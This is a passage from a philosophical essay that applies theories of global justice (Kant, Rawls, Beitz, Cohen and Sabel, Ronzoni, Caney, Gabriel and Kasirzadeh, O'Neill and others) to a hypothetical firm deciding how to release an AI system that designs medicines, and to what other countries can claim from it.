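Rawls argued for a similar duty from different premises. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he held that everyone has a natural duty of justice to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. The duty also requires people to help establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when they can do so without too great a burden on themselves. It is natural in that it does not depend on consent or any other voluntary act, whereas under Rawls's principle of fairness people incur obligations by accepting the benefits of a scheme.

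The second part of Rawls's duty requires people to help make just institutions possible, whereas Nagel asks them only to stand ready to support such institutions. Rawls's duty is weaker than Kant's in one respect, because Kant makes no general exemption for duties that are burdensome. He says that rulers must correct defects in their relations with other states even if they have to sacrifice their own interests, though a state may delay reforming its constitution while its neighbours might conquer it.

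Rawls does not say how much cost is too much. In the medicines example, suppose a regulator would require shared release, which brings A 25 less than immediate release. If that loss counts as a cost of helping to create the regulator, the countries that profit most from having no regulator have the best excuse for not building one. It is more plausible to count only what A could have kept under just terms, such as the money it would spend on inspectors' salaries or the security it would risk if rivals did not join. Counting the 25 assumes that A was entitled to it, which is the point in dispute.

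The natural duty does not establish that the regulator should aim at equal shares between countries. *A Theory of Justice* developed its principles for a more or less closed society and did not discuss how to distribute the world's wealth fairly, according to the introduction to Aurélio, De Angelis and Queiroz's *Sovereign Justice* (2011). When Rawls later addressed international justice, he argued for less demanding distributive principles than those that apply within a state (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The natural duty gives A a reason to help build just institutions, but B would need a further argument to show that justice entitles it to 20 rather than 10.

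### What the firm may do in the meantime

On Kant's view, the firm may deploy its system before the whole world agrees on terms. He thought that a ban on appropriating things before public law existed would put usable things beyond anyone's use, which freedom cannot require. But the firm must treat its terms as provisional, keep them open to revision, and do nothing that would make a later common settlement impossible.

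The last condition extends Kant's view that states may fight only on principles that leave them able to reach a lawful condition afterwards. He forbids them to use assassins and poisoners or to break the terms of a surrender, because such acts destroy the trust that a future peace would need. He defines an unjust enemy as one whose principle of action would make peace impossible if every state followed it. Kant did not apply these limits to new technologies, but if they hold even between enemies at war, they should presumably also apply to a company that sells medicines.

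Immediate release on the firm's own terms leaves C worse off by 10, and C can object that a company abroad has decided how much danger C should live with. Under shared release with compensation, C gains 15, but that figure depends on the firm's own estimate of the risk, which C may dispute. The firm would have to hear that complaint and adjust its terms if a common body later reached a different figure.

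B is in a weaker position, because Kant's theory of property does not entitle it to any particular share of the medicines. B can demand that the firm not treat a division of 60 to 10 as final, and that A join in settling common rules on patents and access. Kant's theory therefore gives B more than Nagel's does, but it does not by itself require shared release.

### Deployments that cannot be undone

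A firm that runs an AI system on its own servers can change the price, add safeguards or withdraw access once a common authority asks it to. If the firm instead publishes the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and no authority could recall every copy. The same is true of a published method of attack. When the added danger to C is serious, such releases fail Kant's test because they permanently settle a question about C's security without C's participation.

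Forbidding everything irreversible, however, would be a mistake. Withholding the firm's medicines is also irreversible for patients in B who die without them. Publishing the system's weights might free B from depending on a supplier that can cut it off at will, and if the system can do little harm, publication removes almost nothing that a later body would need to decide. So whether an act is reversible matters less than whether it takes away a decision in which others have a large stake.

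Some deployments that look reversible also fail. For example, licences that slowly destroy B's drug industry eventually expire, but B does not regain the bargaining power it would need in any later settlement. There is also a problem if a firm deletes its usage records, because no tribunal could then trace an attack to its system or work out what the firm owes. The gravest failure would be to use AI to gain such military or economic superiority that its owner no longer needed anyone's agreement. The owner could still promise to revise its terms, but nobody could enforce the promise.

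### Who must build, and who may be forced to join

If everyone shares the duty to build a global regulator, everyone may in practice fail to act on it, because no company or single government can create one alone. Kant concedes that it is not enough for each person separately to want a lawful constitution, since they must all will it together, but he answers that the duty to repair defective institutions falls especially on those who govern. A Kantian can extend this by asking each party to do what its position allows. Governments can negotiate. Even before any treaty exists, the firm can disclose what it knows about the risks, accept inspection and stop lobbying against common rules.

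This division of labour does not help if A's government refuses to negotiate. Kant allows individuals in a state of nature to force one another into a civil condition, but he does not allow states to do this to other states, because a state already has a legal order that outsiders would have to override. He also rejects force against peoples who have no state. Europeans had claimed that conquering peoples in the Americas, southern Africa and Australia brought them law and civilisation. Kant answers that such purposes do not make the means just, and that nobody may commit even one injustice in order to establish justice more securely afterwards.

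So B and C may not conquer A, or threaten to, in order to bring it into a federation. They may defend themselves. Kant also allows states to unite against one that violates public treaties and take away its power to violate them, as long as they do not divide its territory. He is less clear about whether they may use trade sanctions to make a state join an agreement it never accepted. The firm has no such protection, because it is already subject to A's laws. It may refuse common rules only until A's government compels it to accept them.

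A's veto would therefore succeed in practice, but it would not have the moral effect it has on Nagel's account. A would breach a duty by refusing to join, and people in B and C would still have their claims.

### Whether "provisional" permits too much

Any powerful company can describe its terms as provisional and keep them for decades. Kant's remarks on property add to this worry. He says that people may take possession of as much land as they can defend, as if the soil told them, "If you cannot protect me, neither can you command me." Likewise, he says, a coastal state controls the sea as far as its cannon can reach. Applied to AI, this rule would let whoever has the most computing power claim the most, and would leave everyone else waiting for a settlement that the strongest have no interest in reaching.

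Kantians reply that possession carries this privilege only for those who are prepared to enter a lawful condition. In *On Perpetual Peace*, Kant lets rulers postpone some reforms when haste would defeat their purpose, but not until doomsday. He also treats a peace treaty as void if one side secretly reserves a ground for a future war. By the same standard, a firm that offered B cheap medicines while planning to raise the price once its competitors had gone would not have made a provisional offer. Once a common authority existed, it could revise the holdings of the strong, because those holdings were never conclusive.

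These replies depend on telling sincere willingness from pretence, and nobody yet has the authority to do that. The firm also judges for itself whether its deployment leaves a later settlement possible, so its permission to act without a common authority depends on the same one-sided judgement that made an authority necessary. The firm can reduce the problem by publishing its reasons and letting outsiders in B and C examine them, but it would still choose how to respond to their findings. A Kantian has to accept that, for this reason, the permission to act provisionally becomes harder to defend the longer those who rely on it do nothing to establish a common authority.

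## The view that existing cooperation is enough

Kant derived claims across borders from the fact that people cannot avoid one another. Other philosophers derive them from the ways people in different countries already cooperate, through trade, treaties and joint production. They agree with Nagel that people owe one another fair shares only within some relationship, but they deny that the relationship has to be a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this agreement with the lost city of Atlantis. If it surfaced tomorrow, neither side would think the rest of the world owed its inhabitants distributive justice, because they have never shared an institution or practice with anyone else. The two sides disagree about which shared practices are enough.

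### Accepting benefits and doing one's part

H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fairness in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). When people limit their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right that others who benefit should follow them too. If villagers stop watering their gardens in a drought so that the well will last, a neighbour who drinks from the well but still waters his roses treats them unfairly, even if he never promised anything.

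Rawls adopted the principle in *A Theory of Justice* with two conditions. People incur an obligation only if the scheme is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. He thought nobody could acquire an obligation to intolerably unjust institutions, much as an extorted promise does not bind the person who made it.

Rawls's version is of little use for criticising world trade because it presupposes a just scheme. The firm in country A acquires no obligation by profiting from trade rules that are seriously unjust. If the rules are just, the firm must do its part, but it may already do so by paying its taxes and respecting other companies' patents. The principle does not determine in either case whether B should get 10 or 20 from the medicines. Hart's version does not require the scheme to be just, but it applies only when people restrain themselves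 for a common purpose, and most buying and selling involves no such restraint.

Brian Barry made a similar point in 1982, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He denied that free trade creates duties of fair play, even though it presumably benefits both sides. Trade in pottery and weapons goes back to prehistoric times, he noted, yet nobody thinks that the Beaker Folk and their trading partners formed a single cooperative enterprise.

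Modern trade differs from prehistoric barter because it takes place under common rules on tariffs, patents and investment. But relying on those rules raises the new question of whether they divide the benefits fairly. Rawls thought this question arises for a society's basic structure.

### Why Rawls stopped at fair terms between peoples

Rawls judged economic institutions within a society partly by the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. He argued that people would choose this principle in the original position, an imagined agreement made behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their talents and place in society from them.

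Rawls applied the principle to the basic structure, not to churches, universities or individual choices. Martin (2016) finds two reasons for this in his work. First, institutions are needed to keep the overall pattern of transactions fair, which also leaves individuals free to pursue their own aims. Second, these institutions deeply affect people's prospects and even their hopes. Martin concludes that neither reason requires a basic structure to exist before claims of justice arise. She treats the structure as a constitutive part of justice, which people must build once they have such claims on one another.

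In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls imagined a second original position for representatives of "peoples", his term for organised political societies. The representatives do not know how large, rich or powerful their own people is. They agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, negotiate as equals, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and within limits, and honour human rights. They also accept a duty to help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. They do not choose a global difference principle, because each people knows it has enough to govern itself well and wants no more.

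The duty of assistance is weaker than the difference principle because it ends once every people can sustain a just or decent government. So if B is poor but well governed, A could grow a hundred times richer from AI without owing B anything under this duty. Where the duty does apply, outsiders may fulfil it more through advice and help with institutions than through money.

Rawls's fair terms still offer B some protection. He held that inequality between peoples is unjust when it damages their relations, for example by leaving some unable to negotiate treaties as equals. If A's lead in AI left B with no real influence over patent rules, B could object even if nobody in B was in need. Rawls would probably have expected this to be rare, because he thought well-governed peoples would treat one another as equals whatever their wealth.

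Rawls's main defence of the cut-off is that a people's wealth depends chiefly on its political culture and institutions. Peoples make their own decisions about saving, education and population, and he thought it would be disrespectful to make one people bear the results of another's choices. But Rawls also admits some non-democratic peoples as members in good standing, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, individuals may become poor because of policies they had no part in choosing. Kok-Chor Tan has objected to admitting these peoples at all, arguing that Rawls is wrong to move from tolerating illiberal beliefs within a liberal society to respecting illiberal political cultures. The defence also applies only partly to the medicines. A may have the firm because it invested in its universities, but the added risk of cyberattack did not result from any choice C made about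 saving or education.

Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, finds a deeper problem in Rawls's use of reciprocity, the requirement that people cooperate on terms that others could reasonably accept. Within a society, Rawls rejects a welfare state that guarantees everyone a minimum but ignores inequality above it, because the worst-off could reasonably refuse it. Between peoples, he regards reciprocity as satisfied once the duty of assistance is met. Tan points out that Rawls does not fully explain why a minimum is enough between peoples but not within a society.

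### Beitz's extension to the world economy

In "Justice and International Relations" (1975) and a book later that decade, Charles Beitz argued that Rawls's own premises require principles of justice that apply across borders. If the world's economies depend on one another and international institutions divide the gains, a global scheme of social cooperation already exists. The people in the original position therefore cannot assume that they are choosing principles for a single country, and the veil of ignorance must hide their citizenship as well as their class. Beitz concluded that they would choose the difference principle for the whole world. Thomas Pogge argued similarly in 1989 that nationality is an accident of birth, like race or sex, so global institutions must leave the worst-off at least as well off as they would be under any feasible alternative.

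Beitz's argument requires economic interdependence and shared rules that distribute its benefits, but not a government to enforce the difference principle or even agreement that the principle applies.

Samuel Freeman replies that existing cooperation is not enough. He uses "the basic structure" to mean nearly the whole legal system, including property, contract and commercial law, and he holds that only a unified political authority can create and revise such a system. A Canadian may do most of her business with Americans, but she does it under Canadian law, and the American government has no basic political authority over her.

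Freeman is right that the world has no single legal system. But states write some of their economic law under shared rules, such as the WTO's rules on drug patents. These rules support Beitz's claim that common rules divide the gains from the firm's system. They give less support to his conclusion, since citizens of one country share much more than a patent rule, and a common patent rule could create a claim to fair patent rules but not to equality in everything.

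In "Cosmopolitan Ideals and National Sentiment" (1983), Beitz revised his earlier view and accepted that the case for a global original position need not depend on how much people in different countries cooperate.

### Duties between aid and equality

In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reject the assumption that people owe one another either full equality or only humanitarian aid. They distinguish two forms of statism, the view that what people owe one another depends on whether they share a state. On the weak form, only fellow citizens owe one another equality, but people may have duties across borders that go beyond relieving severe need. On the strong form, which they attribute to Nagel, people who don't share a state owe one another only humanitarian aid. Someone could accept everything Nagel says about equality and still reject the strong form.

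Cohen and Sabel argue that these intermediate duties arise from rule-making that people cannot realistically escape. Their chief example is the WTO. A country cannot pick which WTO rules to accept, and it would lose access to world markets if it left. A defender of Nagel could say that anyone with a complaint about the rules should take it up with her own government, which agreed to them. Cohen and Sabel therefore call this answer "almost facetious", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. They conclude that such a body has a direct rule-making relationship with the citizens of its member states.

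A body in that position must at least give some weight to the interests of everyone under its rules, though perhaps not equal weight. In the medicines case, those who set international patent rules would owe people in B a hearing, reasons they could take seriously, and some effort to avoid terms that shut them out. B could complain if the rules ignored its patients, but not merely because A gained more.

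This position is easier to defend than Beitz's because it requires less of existing institutions and draws weaker conclusions from them. But it leaves the content of the duties vague. Two people who accept that B's interests must count for something could disagree about whether 10 is enough. The position also applies to the release of AI systems only where some body already makes rules that affect that release, as the WTO does for patents.

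### When the lack of an institution is the injustice

The philosopher Miriam Ronzoni asks what follows if global institutions really are too weak to form a basic structure. In *Two Concepts Of The Basic Structure, And Their Relevance To Global Justice*, she argues that whether institutions are just depends on the problems they face as well as on the content of their rules. She imagines a society whose constitution guarantees women equal opportunity and whose schools give them special help. But women there are already well educated, because people expect wives to be good hostesses and teachers of their children. They are held back by the belief that they should stay out of public life. None of the society's institutions is objectionable on its own, but they are unjust because they leave the real obstacle in place.

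Ronzoni then compares international agreements with employment before labour law, when factory owners and workers made unregulated contracts for child labour, dangerous work and very long hours. The lack of labour law was itself the injustice, so it would be odd to conclude that these contracts raised no question of justice because no law covered them. Similarly, when one side has far more power and expertise in negotiating a treaty, the lack of any body that could void an exploitative treaty may be unjust.

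In *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice* (2009), Ronzoni argues that people or states who interact without background justice may have to create institutions to secure it. Rawls used the term for the conditions that make individual agreements fair, such as a reasonable balance of bargaining power. Ronzoni's three possible cases of background injustice are tax competition, company relocations and escalating tariffs, which are higher on more processed goods and so discourage poor countries from making finished ones. AI could be another case if governments relax their safety rules to compete for AI companies, and each fears that a company will leave if that government does not do the same.

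Martin first objects that a basic structure provides background justice, so where no global structure exists there is nothing to erode. But bargaining conditions can be unfair without ever having been fair, as they were for many early factory workers. She also objects that ordinary dealings always disturb background conditions in the long run, so almost any contact across borders would seem to require a global institution. Ronzoni does need to say how much imbalance is too much, and she concedes that her argument shows only that the question is open. Under Martin's stricter test, people must build a global structure once existing global institutions deeply affect their life chances and limit their freedom to deal with one another on fair terms. This test is more precise, but it could miss a danger that comes from companies rather than institutions.

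The table sets out how much each view requires, and whether AI meets the requirement.

| View | What must already exist | What people can then claim | Does it exist for AI in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's principle of fairness | A just scheme whose benefits people have accepted | That others do their part in the scheme | Doubtful, since few would call world trade just |
| Rawls's Law of Peoples | Organised peoples that deal with one another | Fair treaties, and help until they can govern themselves well | Yes |
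| Beitz | Interdependence under shared rules that divide the gains | Rules that favour the worst-off people in the world | Partly, through trade and patents |
| Cohen and Sabel | A rule-making body that people cannot realistically avoid | More than humanitarian concern, but less than equality | For patents, but not for the release of systems |
| Ronzoni | Interaction on seriously unfair terms, with no institution needed | New institutions to make the terms fair | Plausibly |

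None of the five requires a global regulator. On Ronzoni's view, the lack of one may even be the ground for complaint.

### The debt to a worldwide stock of knowledge

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. Two of their five arguments apply the appeal to cooperation directly to AI. The other three, from human rights, beneficence and the luck of birth, do not depend on cooperation.

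One of these begins with what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the global tree of knowledge. AI developers use ideas, data and methods that people have built up over centuries, including the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole. They also depend on people working now, such as miners of rare earths, teachers, transport workers and the taxpayers who fund research. No company or country could have produced all this alone.

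They draw two conclusions. The first concerns science as a practice that continues across generations, whose participants accept a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism: those who take from the common stock of knowledge must add to it. They usually do so by publishing results, but when others could use the results to cause harm, a developer can give something back in another form, such as useful services or investment in education and health. The second is that people who contribute to a joint effort should get something in return, and that those who contribute more have stronger claims.

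Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the standard objection to arguments of this kind. He imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining everyone for a day with music and stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window, and now your turn has come. Nozick thinks you do not have to give up the day, because people cannot put you in debt by giving you things you never asked for. An AI company could likewise argue that it owes nothing for the knowledge it inherited, because it never asked for it.

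Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that developers actively collect this knowledge on an industrial scale, train systems on it and sell the results. They also note that Nozick was asking whether others may force someone to contribute, and that a person can owe a contribution in fairness even if nobody may force her to make it. They give a similar answer to developers who say they never chose to join a scientific practice. Lack of consent may count against coercion, but someone who gains a great deal from a practice still has a duty to contribute to it fairly.

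The reply defeats Nozick's objection as applied to AI companies, which are more like someone who records the broadcasts and sells them than like the listener at the window. But it shows only that the company owes something. A novelist who does all her research in a free public library also uses it actively, and most people would think she should support the library, but not that she owes its other readers a share of her royalties. Under the norm of communalism, scientists are likewise expected to add to knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that spreading material gains widely would be a richer contribution to science. That may be true, but it would not by itself make spreading them a duty.

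Their second conclusion comes closer to a claim on material gains, but it has to account for what developers have already paid. Miners and teachers receive wages, governments receive taxes, and suppliers are paid for their goods. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments are fair. Judging that requires a standard for wages and prices, and market prices cannot be the standard if unequal bargaining power produced them. The argument about contributions therefore depends on an argument about the conditions under which people contributed.

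Reciprocity also seems to exclude anyone who contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise the cases of young children, subsistence farmers and people on remote islands. They consider answering that all human beings own the earth's natural resources in common, so everyone has a claim when companies use them, but this replaces the appeal to contributions with a theory of ownership. Their main answer is the practical one that the best policy is to benefit everyone, because so many people have contributed to a modern AI system and nobody could trace each person's contribution.

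That rule is sensible for a fund that pays billions of people, since checking each claim would cost more than it saved. But it gives no claim to someone known to have contributed nothing. It also leaves the amount open, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and a very small payment to each person would satisfy the idea that everyone should get something.

### The claims of those who live under the world economy

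The other argument rests on features of the world economy, not on who helped to build AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh identify three that raise questions of justice when they occur within a country. People in different countries cooperate through trade and finance, treaties and sanctions enforce the system's rules, and the system deeply affects people who never chose to join it. They conclude that principles of justice either already apply to this system or ought to regulate it.

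They do not choose between Beitz's principles and weaker ones, because they think the present economy fails both. Hunger affects 650 million people, and 150 million children are stunted. They also criticise particular rules, including trade rules that protect industries in rich countries and those that let whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources.

The figures on hunger are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. Nagel and Rawls also regard mass hunger as a moral emergency, so the figures cannot show that people have claims beyond a decent minimum. The criticism of trade rules is more relevant, because a rule can be biased against a country even if everyone there has enough to eat.

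This argument is based on rules that people have to live under, whether or not they want what the rules bring. Nozick's objection does little to weaken it, because the argument does not depend on anyone incurring a debt by receiving benefits. The argument also applies to most people who contributed nothing to AI. For example, a farmer who has never produced any training data still sells her crops at prices that trade rules affect.

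The argument is less clear about why AI companies should correct the injustice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that the responsibility falls first on wealthy countries and on those who gain most from global supply chains. When these fail to act, it spreads to others who have the power to help, including AI developers, because technology strongly affects living standards. But banks, oil companies and rich individuals also have the power to help. On this reasoning, the firm in A is one of many parties that must help, and what it owes depends on both what the others are doing and what it has gained.

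It is also unclear how much people can claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh believe that everyone should receive something significant, that inventors may receive more, and that nobody may keep the benefits to themselves. They accept that ordinary sales may be enough if people can afford the technology. If most patients in B could afford the firm's medicines, B's gain of 10 from immediate release might therefore be enough, even though B would gain 20 from shared release.

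### What C can claim in the medicines example

Suppose mines in C supplied metals for the firm's computers, or hospitals there supplied the patient records used to train its system. Immediate release then leaves C, a contributor to the project, worse off than if the project had never existed.

On Nagel's view, the firm could pay C 10 for the harm and owe it nothing more, as long as nobody was in severe need. Reciprocity would require more, since C would have contributed without getting anything in return. How much more depends on what the firm has already paid. If C sold its metals for 5 less than it would have got by bargaining on equal terms, the firm would owe it 15, leaving A with 45, B with 10 and C with 5. If the firm had paid a fair price, C would have no further claim as a supplier, just as the shop that sold the firm its desks has no claim on its profits. Patient records are harder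 to value if hospitals gave them away. A natural return would be access to the medicines designed using the records.

So C's contribution strengthens its claim but does not show that the firm must choose shared release, which would give C 15. Beitz's principle comes closer to showing this. If the three countries started out equally rich and had equal populations, shared release would be best for the worst-off country. The lowest figure for any country would be 15 under shared release, −10 under immediate release and 0 if the firm withheld the system. But the difference principle applies to institutions. Under it, patent and trade rules that made immediate release the most profitable choice would be unjust, but it would not directly determine what the firm should do under those rules.

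Suppose that C supplied nothing to the project but trades with the rest of the world. It has no claim as a contributor, and it cannot appeal to the difficulty of tracing contributions if everyone knows that it made none. It can still object to the harm, and it can demand fair economic rules because it has to live under them. B is in much the same position if it only buys the medicines, except that it has suffered no harm. Beitz would let both compare their shares with A's, whereas Cohen and Sabel would give them a hearing and some weight in the rules.

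The hardest case for this family of views is a version of C that supplied nothing and hardly trades, but whose hospital and power station run on computers that criminals could attack. The firm owes C compensation for harm, as it would on Nagel's view. Once the firm has paid the 10, cooperation gives no reason for it to do more, though people in C still live with a danger that others created for their own benefit. Reglitz (2011), in *Global Egalitarianism as a Practice-Independent Ideal*, objects to theories that base justice on shared practices because they cannot properly account for people who are affected by a practice but take no part in it. He concludes that equality matters between all human beings, whatever practices they share.

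## The view that fairness needs no institution

Cosmopolitans think a person in country C has claims of justice simply because she is a person, even if she sells nothing abroad and supplied nothing to the firm in A. Simon Caney's *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) is one of the fullest defences of this view. Caney borrows Thomas Pogge's definition of cosmopolitanism, which has three elements, none of which requires an institution: individual people, not nations or states, are what ultimately matters; every living person matters equally; and everyone must recognise this, not only a person's compatriots.

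Caney follows Beitz in distinguishing moral cosmopolitanism from institutional cosmopolitanism, which holds that there should be global political bodies. People can accept the moral doctrine and still oppose world government, as Kant did.

### Claims that people have as persons

Caney begins with the reasons philosophers give for justice within a country. Some appeal to need or the capacity to flourish, others to basic interests such as avoiding starvation. Followers of Rawls often appeal to people's ability to form a plan of life and to act justly. Foreigners have these features too, so Caney concludes that the usual arguments for fair shares at home also support fair shares across borders. The philosopher Samuel Black calls it a fallacy to base rights on features that everyone has and then reserve those rights for members of one society.

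Caney also imagines two economies, one rich and one very poor, whose members know of each other but have no contact. Two people, one in each economy, have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard. If justice applies only among people who interact, the poorer person has no claim on the richer economy, and Caney can find nothing about either person that would justify this. Philosophers who tie justice to cooperation often say that nobody should fare worse because of where they were born, and that principle also applies to someone born into the poor economy.

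This argument is effective against anyone who objects to domestic inequality because it is undeserved, but less effective against Nagel. He bases equality among citizens on the fact that they are subject to the same law and are also its authors, which is not true of the two people in the example. Caney accepts that a critic could defeat his argument by showing a morally relevant difference between the domestic and global cases. Nagel claims to have found one, so they still disagree about whether that difference is morally relevant.

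Caney tentatively proposes that everyone has a right to subsistence, that nobody should have worse opportunities because of their nationality, that people should get equal pay for equal work, and that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Only the right to subsistence resembles Nagel's humanitarian duty. The other three principles would apply even if nobody were hungry.

Caney judges political institutions mainly by how well they advance these claims. He favours strong global bodies on this basis because, without them, rich states can treat their duties as optional and governments do too little about shared problems such as pollution. His reasoning would support an AI regulator, but as a means of satisfying claims that people already have.

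Caney also thinks people have a democratic right to influence the political and economic forces that affect their ability to exercise their rights. He refers to rights deliberately, to answer Nozick's point that if four men want to marry the same woman, her decision affects them all deeply, yet none of them gets a vote on it. Caney answers that the men have no rights at stake. Patients whose hospital might lose its computers do have rights at stake, so for them a forum with real influence over AI would be part of what justice requires.

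### A claim to benefit from technology

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, apply this way of thinking to technology. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit from technologies that can transform many aspects of life and do enormous good. In their view, an opportunity to benefit is not enough if people cannot use it. They think people probably also have claims to a say in how the technology is governed and to protection from its risks, but their thesis does not cover these.

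Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights draws on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought economic development depended on access to science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that people have rights to what a minimally decent life requires, and so have a claim on a technology when it is the only way, or the best feasible way, to secure those things. Medicines are among the clearest cases, since the need for a drug during an epidemic can override its owner's right to exclusive control.

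They admit three limits. Most everyday uses of AI may not yet be necessary for human rights. It is unclear whether technologists or states must meet the claims. The claims end once people's basic rights are secure, although that threshold may rise as technology changes what counts as a decent life. This argument would help a patient in B who needs one of the firm's drugs, but it would not support B's complaint that it gets 10 when it could have had 20.

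The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good to others, has no such limit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. After a Flemish surgeon published a similar device in 1723, forceps became standard within a decade. Act consequentialists, who think everyone must bring about the best overall outcome, would readily condemn the family. They would also require shared release of the medicines system, if the figures measure well-being, because shared release totals 70 and immediate release totals 60.

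Many people find act consequentialism too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the weaker principle that people should do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice. They acknowledge that advanced AI is expensive to build, but argue that the sacrifice should be measured against the good it makes possible. They grant that some philosophers measure sacrifice in absolute terms and that others doubt whether beneficence is a duty at all. Even on their own measure, the weaker principle may not require shared release. A would give up 25 so that B and C could gain 35 between them, which is worthwhile but hardly a small sacrifice.

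Duties of beneficence also may not give anyone a claim to help. In her Holberg Prize lecture, *Justice without Ethics* (2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill recalls that Europeans traditionally regarded these duties as imperfect, with no matching rights. On that view, a firm that kept its medicines to itself could act wrongly without treating B unfairly.

The argument from birthplace starts from fairness. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reason that if it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, those with better luck should help to correct this, and that technology is a powerful means of doing so. The argument applies to every advanced technology and extends beyond basic needs.

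They concede that many people who find such luck unfair deny that anyone has a duty to correct it. They must also explain why the remedy should be technology and not money. They reply that access to technology shapes people's opportunities for a long time, and that the necessary transfers of money are not happening. These are good practical reasons to share technology, but they suggest that the underlying claim is to a fair chance in life. If B's government could give its people that chance in some other way, then on this argument they would no longer have a special claim on the firm's medicines.

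Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call their thesis "mechanism agnostic" because it sets a standard for judging arrangements but does not prescribe one. A firm might give a technology away, subsidise it, sell it at prices people can afford, or share the returns. Which of these works is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the technology and its risks. A global regulator is therefore one possible way to satisfy the claim, which exists whether or not anyone creates such a regulator.

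### What people can do with a benefit

Counting goods or money can miss how much they help, because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. A drug that must stay cold, for example, does little for a village without electricity, even if a firm supplies it free. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) therefore assesses AI with the capabilities approach, developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be. Nussbaum lists ten that a life of dignity requires, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that justice requires at least a threshold level of each.

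Sahebi and Formosa argue that AI makes these thresholds harder to reach in many low- and middle-income countries. People there mine minerals and do low-paid, sometimes traumatic work for AI companies, and may miss most of the benefits. They also object that the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China in practice write AI regulations that other countries must live with but had little part in drafting. A stronger regulator controlled by the same few powers would not resolve this objection.

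In her principles for the world as a whole, Nussbaum says that multinational companies should promote capabilities wherever they operate. She also calls for a global public sphere that is "thin" and decentralised but still forceful, which is much less than a world state.

The approach improves on the medicines table by taking into account what B's gain of 10 enables people there to do. But because it uses thresholds, B has little ground for complaint if everyone there is already above them, however much more A gains.

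### Claims that nobody in particular has to meet

O'Neill doubts that a claim to goods is a right at all when nobody in particular has to meet it. O'Neill (2004), in *Global justice*, argues that people do not take the rights of the poor seriously unless they match them with obligations that somebody can carry out. It is not enough to assign the obligations to states or "the international community" if these lack the power to fulfil them. Stephanie Collins's *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights* sets out the reasoning behind objections of this kind:

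1. If someone has a right, at least one particular agent wrongs her by not fulfilling it.
2. Everyone can refrain from torturing everyone else, so a right against torture holds against each person even where there are no institutions.
3. Nobody can supply food or medicine to everyone who needs it, and nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. No agent therefore owes these goods to every human being.
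4. If each agent may choose whom to help, no particular person can complain that a particular agent did not choose her.
5. Institutions can match people with those who must provide for them, but rights that depend on such arrangements are not rights that people have simply as human beings.

Assigning the duty to humanity as a whole does not solve the problem. Collins points out that humanity cannot make decisions, and if some people do their part and others do not, then not everyone wrongs those who go without.

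This is a serious objection to a general right to benefit from AI. If it succeeds, the claims of people in B cannot exist without an institution, as in meaning (1). But the institution need not be a global regulator. A treaty obliging A to license medicines to B would identify who owes what, as would a law in A binding its own companies.

The objection also depends on having many possible providers, none able to help everyone. Many people could give a hungry stranger money, but only the firm in A can license its drug designs, and it can choose shared release without anyone's cooperation. It is therefore reasonably clear whom B must ask for access to the designs, but much less clear who owes B factories, clinics or a share of the world's AI profits.

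Elizabeth Ashford's *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties* questions the contrast between the second and third steps. She observes that serious harms increasingly result from the behaviour of huge numbers of people, few or none of whom can be singled out as responsible for what happened to a particular victim. Institutions may be as necessary for allocating duties not to harm as for allocating duties to help. She concludes that rights against harm and rights to help are both genuine before the institutions exist, and that both are reasons to create them. The cyberattacks in C fit her description. If the lack of a clear duty-bearer cancelled B's claim to medicines, it would also threaten C's claim against harm, a claim even Nagel accepts.

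### Dividing the duties

Henry Shue agrees that nobody can have a duty to provide for everyone. According to a 2021 summary of his "Mediating Duties" (1988), he argues that universal rights do not imply universal duties to supply what people have a right to, so people must divide the work. Institutions can combine small contributions that would achieve little if uncoordinated. He would make existing organisations, including multinational companies, respect human rights and spend some of their resources on fulfilling them. On this account, the lack of an assigned provider is a reason to organise provision. Caney similarly argues that if nobody can yet deliver what people have a right to, everyone has a duty to support institutions that would.

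Collins answers such replies by arguing that if others owe someone only support for institutions, she has a right to that support but not to the goods themselves. Even if Collins is correct, people in B would already have a claim on others to help build those institutions.

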